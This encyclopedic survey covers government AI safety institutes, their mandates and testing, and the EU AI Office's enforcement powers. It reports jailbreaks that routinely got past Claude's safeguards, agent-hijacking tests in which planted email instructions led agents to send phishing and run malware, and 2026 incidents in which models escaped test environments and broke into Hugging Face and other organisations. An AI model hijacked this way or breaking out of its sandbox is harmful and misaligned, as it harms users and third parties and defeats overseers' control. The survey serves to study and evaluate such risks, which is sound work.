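# The First Wave of AI Safety Institutes: Technical Government Bodies Without Regulatory Powers

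## The first institutes and how the 2024 report defines them

An AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two around a summit in early November 2023, and Japan opened a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a policy brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls these three the "first wave" and describes them as a single type of organisation. Each belonged to a government, relied on technical specialists, concentrated on the safety of the most advanced AI and had no power to regulate it. The brief dates from October 2024, when the oldest institute was eleven months old. It suggests that the design may be the first in AI governance that several governments had adopted in much the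 same form.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) quotes the British government's definition, which covers models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the best current ones. The threshold rises as models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one a few years later.

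A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Testers might check how much a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, whether it can carry out long series of actions on its own, or how easily a user can get around its refusals.

Regulatory powers are legal authority to demand information or access, set binding rules, block a release or impose penalties. A laboratory that only tests food and reports the results lacks these powers, unlike an inspector who can close a kitchen.

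### From a British taskforce to three institutes

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a different purpose. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for the taskforce, which was modelled on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. (Foundation models are large systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that are trained on huge amounts of data and can be used for many tasks.) The UK Government's launch announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, was mostly about growth. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability, wide adoption across the economy and pilots in public services within six months. They presented safety largely as a way to make businesses and the public trust the technology enough to use it.

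On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament, in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. By then its chair, Ian Hogarth, had recruited an advisory board that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Its tasks still included public-sector uses of AI.

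Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from Donelan (2023) to a House of Lords committee. The institute formally launched on 2 November, as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park closed. It took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the technology department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British AI capability. The narrow safety remit that Araujo and colleagues treat as a defining trait therefore came about half a year into the project, partly because the institute did not inherit all of the taskforce's work.

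The founding paper, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to run evaluations, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The government argued that this work should be done inside the state because most evaluations of the best models took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results, and because tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute was "not a regulator", would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe. Its evaluations were meant only to help people understand what a system can do, not to serve as a pass/fail test.

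Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute in a speech at the same summit on 1 November, one day before the British launch, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The institute (hereafter "the US center", after its later names) was to support the Commerce Department's duties under an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed earlier that week. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with a long history in measurement and technical standards, and its first tasks reflected that history. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) lists standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers.

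Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, described a somewhat broader job in a July 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. Her staff combined testing, guidance and research, a mixture she thought unusual for a government body. She said existing regulators already had authority over particular uses of AI, such as lending or hiring decisions, while her institute dealt with the underlying frontier models. These were so new and changed so fast that the institute had to be nimble, which she gave as the reason it was "not a regulatory organization". Her institute and the British taskforce shared an idea and drew on the same small pool of people. Paul Christiano, her head of AI safety, had sat on the taskforce's advisory board the year before.

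Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced an institute in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which belongs to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) listed its provisional duties as studying standards for safety evaluation, examining evaluation methods, and cooperating with the British and American institutes. The list did not include testing frontier models. The Japan AI Safety Institute's slide presentation from that June, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), states that the institute is "not an R&D organization". Araujo and colleagues accordingly placed it "downstream", meaning that it would take up evaluations the British and Americans had developed.

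### Three characteristics and three exclusions

Araujo and colleagues define the first institutes slightly differently in the brief's summary and its main text. In the summary, the fundamental characteristics include a clear safety mandate, the status of a technical government institution, and a lack of regulatory powers. In the main text, the characteristics are that the institutes are safety-focused, governmental and technical. Araujo and colleagues then list traits they consider "relatively incompatible" with the first wave: responsibility for everything to do with AI, a complex bureaucracy, and regulatory powers. The main text's version is more useful because it includes reasons.

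The 2024 report uses "safety" in the same sense as the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that countries signed at the summit. The term covers risks from frontier AI, whether from deliberate misuse or failures of control, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the leading worries. The report argues that agencies already working on medicine, finance and schooling are better placed to handle the changes AI will bring to those fields. But no existing agency specialises in frontier AI, and the models improve so quickly that a government needs a dedicated body whose staff work on nothing else just to catch up.

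Being part of government gives an institute authority, legitimacy, money and staff. According to the 2024 report, it probably also helps the institute bargain for access to models, since a company that refuses a voluntary test risks stronger enforcement later. (This works only while companies believe that another part of the state might take such action.) An institute inside government may also see sensitive information that a charity or university could not. The report also suggests that public status lowers the risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body's judgment bends towards the industry it oversees, at least compared with an industry-run scheme.

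According to the 2024 report, technical expertise lets an institute argue from evidence, move fast with little political friction, and work with research centres at home and abroad. It also helps with recruitment. The report's examples of such experts are Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving at the UK institute, known for work on "AI safety via debate". The report does not claim that only the institutes had such experts. Britain's research funding agency, ARIA, ran its own Safeguarded AI programme at the same time.

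The exclusions follow from the same concern with speed and focus. The report argues that AI policy is already too large for one small body and belongs with several agencies or a high-level ministry. An institute's advantage is that it can work on one urgent problem whose solution every other agency needs. The report also observes that bureaucracy grows around power, because bodies that allocate budgets, distribute welfare or make political appointments must be able to show that they acted openly and fairly, which takes rules and time. An institute with a few technical functions avoids most of that. The exclusion of regulatory powers rests on the same argument, since they would bring the bureaucracy back, along with political conflict in a field where a great deal of money is at stake.

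The British and American institutes fit this definition closely, but Japan's fits it more loosely. Its own presentation allows a flexible scope that includes social impact, governance, content and data. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency, and gives no special place to frontier models. The institute also doesn't look especially free of bureaucracy. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations founded it jointly, a council of ministries deliberates on important matters, and a steering committee meets monthly to report to that council. It was certainly governmental, and its duties were to advise and study, with no power to compel. But its connection to the other two is as much historical as structural, because the 2024 report points out that the British process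 that led to Bletchley inspired all three.

### Seven jurisdictions in 2024

Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AISI or something like one. The sums below are those of 2024.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Main activities | Funding as reported in 2024 | The authors' classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 | First wave |
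| US | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing and setting standards | $10 million for 2024/25 | First wave |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing standards | Unclear | First wave |
| EU | AI Office | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | €46.5 million, set-up funding | Contemporary with the first wave, but distinct |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million, set-up funding in 2022 | Potentially similar |
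| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million | Potentially similar |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear | Potentially a new trend |

The amounts in the funding column are not directly comparable. Most come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. They cover one year's money in the American case, five years' in the Canadian, and start-up grants in Singapore and Brussels. The British entry merges two promises. The £100 million was the initial investment in the taskforce. The UK Government also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Britain's funding lead over the United States was therefore larger than the table suggests, even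 though most of the leading AI companies are American.

The EU AI Office falls outside the first wave because it has responsibilities across the whole European AI market and enforces a law, the AI Act. It still resembles an AISI in some ways: it has an AI safety unit, plans evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity, and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. CFG went further than Araujo and colleagues, saying that the Office "is not an AI Safety Institute". According to CFG, the European Commission gave the Office those duties only later, when countries announced an international network of institutes in May 2024.

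CFG also compared how fast the bodies had hired, counting from the day each announced its senior leadership. The US center had a head of AI safety within 74 days, while the Office still had none after 104. This is some evidence that the first-wave design helps with speed, but the cause is unclear because the Office also differed from the others in its powers, its breadth and its origin in an existing structure. Origin alone seems a poor explanation for the Office's slower pace, because Singapore also converted an existing body, and CFG credits it with having already tested a frontier model for weaknesses.

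The 2024 report had too little information to classify Singapore and Canada. Singapore had redirected its Digital Trust Centre towards safety and evaluations, but it was unclear whether the centre had become the same sort of organisation. Canada's plans sounded similar, but there was no public news of them. The report left China out of the count. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed, but it appeared to have little government involvement and had no website in Chinese, and it was unclear whether the projects it listed were its own work.

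France's status was undecided for a different reason. Its evaluation centre did similar work to the first-wave institutes, but the government prioritised innovation over safety and had recast the next summit, due in Paris in February 2025, as an "AI Action Summit". The 2024 report suggested that France might usher in a "second wave" of institutes that pursue innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety. This model could appeal to more countries, especially developing ones. The report cited India, where much of the discussion concerned health, education and agriculture. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) noted that by late October India had announced consultations on its own institute.

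The guess about France was half right. At the Paris summit, President Macron called for "innovation and acceleration", as the Atlantic Council recorded. The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which opened days earlier on 31 January 2025, is harder to classify. It brings together four existing public bodies. One of them, the national testing laboratory LNE (2025), gave INESIA's purposes as national security and the public trust on which wide adoption of AI depends, so adoption is included but security comes first. The meaning of "second wave" has also changed. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* uses it for newer institutes in India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel, without suggesting that they share a philosophy.

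### Description and advice

The 2024 report set these boundaries for practical reasons. Governments that wanted an institute faced a confusing choice of models, and the new international network would need some idea of who qualified as a member. The report describes the result as "a simplified snapshot rather than a timeless prescription" and warns that it might miss features particular to individual institutes.

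Much of the 2024 report explains why institutes without regulatory powers work. Araujo and colleagues write that the institutes "have benefited" from being small and that a narrow set of functions has protected them from burdensome duties. In October 2024, they had only three organisations, none of them a year old, and one regulator for comparison to test these causal claims. They also advise that in most jurisdictions an institute is "quite likely" to pursue its core mission better if it stays out of regulation, though they grant elsewhere that a single agency with both the expertise and the powers might write better rules.

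## What the institutes did in 2024 and the dispute over their lack of powers

Araujo and colleagues sort the first-wave institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, all of which centre on safety evaluations. Research produces the tests, standards work turns the useful ones into common procedures, and cooperation gives governments and companies shared measurements to base their arguments on.

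By October 2024 only the UK institute had published much evaluation work, while the US center had the most detailed plans. The UK institute's tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, with test results as part of the evidence. The US center's July 2024 draft guide to managing misuse risk was closer to policy advice, covering topics such as how to define risk thresholds and protect a model from theft.

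Araujo and colleagues distinguish between developing standards and setting them. Developing a standard means finding the best practice and writing it up as a guideline. Setting one means turning that guideline into an actionable and often enforceable rule. The UK institute only developed standards, because Britain left setting them to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The US center planned to help set standards at home and internationally, and its parent, NIST, already had influence abroad. Japan had aligned its AI guidelines for business with NIST's 2023 risk management framework, and the Japan institute published a document mapping one onto the other.

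That borrowing fits Japan's "downstream" role of adopting tests that the British and Americans built. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU and Canada to take the same role, because they had less money, fewer specialists and weaker access to the top AI companies.

Cooperation included the summits, agreements between institutes to share what they learned from companies, and an international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio. Thirty jurisdictions had commissioned the report at Bletchley, asking for a summary of existing research with no policy recommendations.

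Araujo and colleagues value evaluations partly because passing or failing one "should lead to predefined actions". In 2024 nobody had specified those actions, and the UK institute's founding paper had ruled out pass/fail tests.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The UK institute and the US center jointly carried out pre-deployment testing of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, examining the model before the American company Anthropic released it. They relied on voluntary access, meaning that Anthropic let them test the model although no law required it to. The US center had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2024. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November.

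NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate British and American tests in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. Some tests were sets of questions, while in others experts watched the model work or tried to break its safeguards. Many were agent tasks, in which the testers' software sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes a command. The software runs the command in an isolated virtual environment, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again, until the model finishes or runs out of steps.

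Staff first tried the model on a separate set of tasks, then fixed prompts and environments that might have been limiting its performance (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Without that step, a capable model can look harmless because the testers set it up badly. The institutes compared the results with those of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
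|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything. On the 40 American challenges, scores of 32.5% and 35% differ by only one task, 13 solved versus 14. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, which for 13 successes in 40 tasks is a little over seven percentage points, much larger than the 2.5-point gap. The testers had also tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models to avoid missing a jump in dangerous ability, which makes the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair.

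In biology, the US center found that the model scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice research questions. When given bioinformatics software, the model beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

The safeguard results were clearer. American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most attempts using publicly available jailbreaks. British testers, who also had private jailbreaks, got past them routinely. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse.

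Anthropic received the initial findings before the release, but the institutes had no authority to make the company fix problems, allow longer testing or delay the release. The institutes wrote in their technical report that nobody should read the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release, and that more time and resources would support firmer conclusions. They planned more extensive tests after release, "as enabled by their agreements" with the companies. According to NIST, a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 that December, covered biology, cybersecurity and software, but not safeguards.

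### The argument for having no powers

Araujo and colleagues argue for institutes without regulatory powers because such powers bring bureaucracy and political conflict. Without these, they say, an institute can stay small and technical, which helps it recruit leading researchers. Companies can also work with it more easily because it cannot punish them. The institute can still support enforcement by advising other agencies on what it finds and leaving them to act.

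The steps about bureaucracy and politics are plausible, but the one about recruitment is weaker. Araujo and colleagues link the institutes' success in hiring to their technical focus, but a regulator could have a technical unit too. The last step is weaker still, because there was no enforcer for the institutes to advise on frontier models. In 2024 neither Britain nor the United States had a regulator that could order changes to such a model or delay its release. As Elizabeth Kelly had said, American regulators dealt with particular uses of AI.

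The claim about cooperation is hard to reconcile with Araujo and colleagues' own remark that the risk of stronger enforcement probably helped the institutes get access. If it did, the institutes' friendly relations with companies depended on a threat that ministers and legislators controlled and could drop at any time.

In November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that companies had agreed to tests before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. In April 2024, Politico published Vincent Manancourt's article "Rishi Sunak Promised to Make AI Safe. Big Tech's Not Playing Ball". Araujo and colleagues cite it for the claim that companies had failed to cooperate with the UK institute's attempts to get access. They add that the institute denied this, but do not say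 who was right. Outsiders could hardly tell, because a voluntary arrangement does not require anyone to record a refusal.

That same spring, officials in the UK's technology department had begun drafting a law on the most potent dangers of AI, according to GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*. It was unclear how far the law would go. By the end of the year the institutes had completed two joint tests. In 2025 the prospect of a law receded. A Labour source told the Guardian that the bill was "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

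The order of events fits the idea that companies grant access when they face the threat of law, but a handful of events cannot prove it. Companies had other reasons to cooperate. They got expert testing from people with access to secret government knowledge, and they could tell customers that a government had examined the model. The threat was probably one of several causes, and the institutes had little control over any of them.

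### Four objections

Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in "Safety First?" (May 2024) that evaluations alone cannot show that a model is safe. According to Araujo and colleagues' summary, they argued that developers can game benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), that these methods cover bias and unfairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in the many places where people will use it.

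Araujo and colleagues reply that an institute could publish its priorities and explain why it takes some problems first. This addresses the complaint about neglected topics but not the scientific objection, which the joint test supports. The institutes themselves warned that users would probably get more out of the model, and get around more of its safeguards, than the testers had in their limited time. Keeping tests secret is a partial answer to gaming, and 32 of the 47 British cybersecurity challenges were privately developed. Observing a model in real use would better show what limited testing misses, but that again requires the company's consent.

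Critics on the other side argue that attention to safety harms innovation and national competitiveness. Araujo and colleagues attribute this view mainly to American interest groups, and illustrate the rivalry with China with a commentary by Kara Frederick and Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That commentary dates from 11 October 2023, three weeks before the US center was announced, so it cannot have been criticizing the center. Their European example concerns the AI Act, which is a law. Both examples express worries about regulation. Araujo and colleagues again suggest a list of priorities, which is unlikely to satisfy critics who object to prioritizing safety at all. A plainer answer is that an institute without regulatory powers cannot hold a company back, though this also limits what the institute can do when a test goes badly.

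A more practical complaint is that the institutes duplicate the work of existing organizations. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already write technical standards, and the United Nations already represents the developing countries that the first institutes left out. China has said it would prefer cooperation to run mainly through the UN. The institutes may also repeat one another's work, so each new country that joins may add less than the last.

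Araujo and colleagues reply that the older organisations are slow and that institutes could lend them expertise. They also suggest that countries could specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, could work on the governance of computing power because of their place in the chip supply chain. They consider some overlap useful as an extra line of defence. They concede that specialisation could make a company hesitate to share secrets with a research institute whose partner abroad sits inside a regulator.

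The reply that some overlap is useful has the best support. In the joint test, two teams using different jailbreaks reached the same conclusion about Claude's safeguards, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. But this is a better argument for adding a second team than a seventh, particularly if the seventh runs public benchmarks the company has already run.

Regulatory capture is the most serious of the four objections because it concerns the cooperation with companies that makes the testing possible. Araujo and colleagues describe that cooperation as productive, but critics saw it differently. An early example is the Open Markets Institute's *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*, about a Guardian article that its Europe director, Max von Thun, co-wrote in November 2023. It accused the Bletchley summit of favouring big technology companies over civil society and urged governments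 to legislate instead of letting those companies take the lead. Araujo and colleagues also worry that officials close to an industry may oversee it gently, and that voluntary testing may reduce the appetite for binding rules.

They recommend that the institutes be transparent, keep strictly to technical work and leave regulation to others. A company has less to gain from influencing an institute that makes no binding decisions, but the institute has more to lose from annoying the company, because its next test depends on the company's goodwill. There is no evidence that this dependence softened the 2024 findings, and the blunt results on Claude's safeguards suggest that it didn't. Regulators can also become too close to an industry, but a company could not end a regulator's access by declining to take part.

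TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented the UK institute as a place where researchers could look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Working outside industry does not, however, determine who decides what the researchers may test or what the public learns. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 60 lawmakers accused Google's AI laboratory of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, despite commitments Google had signed at a summit in 2024. They made the accusation in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Because the commitments were voluntary, public embarrassment was almost the only remedy.

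### What the EU AI Office can demand

Unlike the first-wave institutes, the EU AI Office has had regulatory powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year earlier, but the law gave companies that year to adjust before the European Commission, which includes the Office, could enforce them. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office may demand technical documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it where necessary (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Under Article 101, the Office can also fine companies that refuse to give access.

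In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

The Office started with the mildest of these tools, formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Makers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity,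 safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

They followed a summer of incidents. OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He called on the Office to use its powers more actively.

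OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed documents voluntarily, but the EU AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The Office can therefore press a company on who outside it has tested its models, whereas a company need not answer an institute that relies on voluntary access.

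Araujo and colleagues' argument about speed still has some force. The Office opened in early 2024 but had to wait until August 2026 for its enforcement powers, while the British and American institutes were testing unreleased models within about a year of their launch. Legislators chose that delay, and officials didn't cause it, but a body that has to wait for a law is still slower. The Office's powers have also attracted political pressure, as Araujo and colleagues predicted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

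The law may also have gaps. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal probes could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

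## The US center since 2025: new names, a new mission and closer ties to the White House

Unlike the EU AI Office, the US center has never had regulatory powers. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had been the basis for the center's first tasks. The center survived because the Commerce Department had created it inside NIST and could keep it going. But no statute required the department to do so, and the center's future depended on what the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted from it.

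### The first renaming

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, although the institute had no power to censor or regulate. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

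The center's tasks, as listed in the same statement, changed less than Lutnick's remarks suggest. The center stayed within NIST and would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines, and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security. The statement named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

Many of the new tasks concerned foreign rivals. The center was to compare American and "adversary" AI systems, track the adoption of foreign systems, and check them for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It was also to defend American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international AI standards.

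The list omits standards for authenticating AI-generated content and test environments for researchers, both of which were among the tasks from November 2023. The word "safety" appears only in the center's old name. The department didn't mention the danger that developers might lose control of their own systems, although its wording allowed for risks beyond the three examples.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The task list supports MacKenzie's view of the testing itself, but Carvao's view of its purpose. Of the traits in the 2024 description, the safety mandate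 changed most. The diplomatic task also does not fit a purely technical body well, because no laboratory test can show that a foreign law is burdensome.

### Public tests of Chinese models

The center's first major evaluation under its new name covered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to study frontier models from China and publish the results. The center tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standardised sets of tasks), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025. Some benchmarks were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

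The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

The security gaps were larger. In an agent hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert the agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details in a simulated environment. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

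The 8% figure comes from one common technique, and an attacker can try many, so it does not by itself show that American safeguards had improved since the 2024 test of Claude. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, about three models from one company, than the one Lutnick drew. He presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

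The center went on to test other Chinese models, and in November 2025 it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had been the most capable Chinese model at its release. On 1 May 2026, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that estimated how far China's best model was behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). Averaging scores would have been misleading because some tasks are much harder than others, so the testers used item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions.

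In the version the testers chose, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The testers fitted abilities and difficulties to all the results together, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

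DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, giving GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of only about two months. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On the public science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

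The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which gave little support to Lutnick's argument. Both facts are some evidence that politics influenced the choice of subject more than the results.

### Private tests of American models

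The center also tested American models before release, but the public learned much less about the results. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

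Developers often gave the center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, whereas the 2025 task list had referred to unclassified evaluations. Specialists from other agencies could take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

In one respect, this was the first-wave approach at its most successful, because a small body without legal powers had persuaded more of the leading companies to hand over unreleased models. But NIST announced only the number of evaluations, not their results, whereas the institutes had published their findings on Claude in 2024.

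### Two directors and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the center's director, then pushed him out four days after he started. The Hill reported that this was because of his ties to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February over contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company had refused to drop the terms, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong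 hacking abilities, according to an Axios report cited in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

Chris Fall replaced Burns but resigned in July, after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though PYMNTS cites a report that the post was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the center's acting director.

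Burns's dismissal counts against two of the advantages that Araujo and colleagues saw in having no regulatory powers: less political conflict and easier hiring. Many people who know frontier models well have worked for the few companies that build them, so a quarrel between the government and one company can disqualify good candidates.

The center's place in government was also shifting. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary process for testing advanced models before wider release. In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the job of building classified tests of models' cyber abilities and deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST,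 had only a consulting role.

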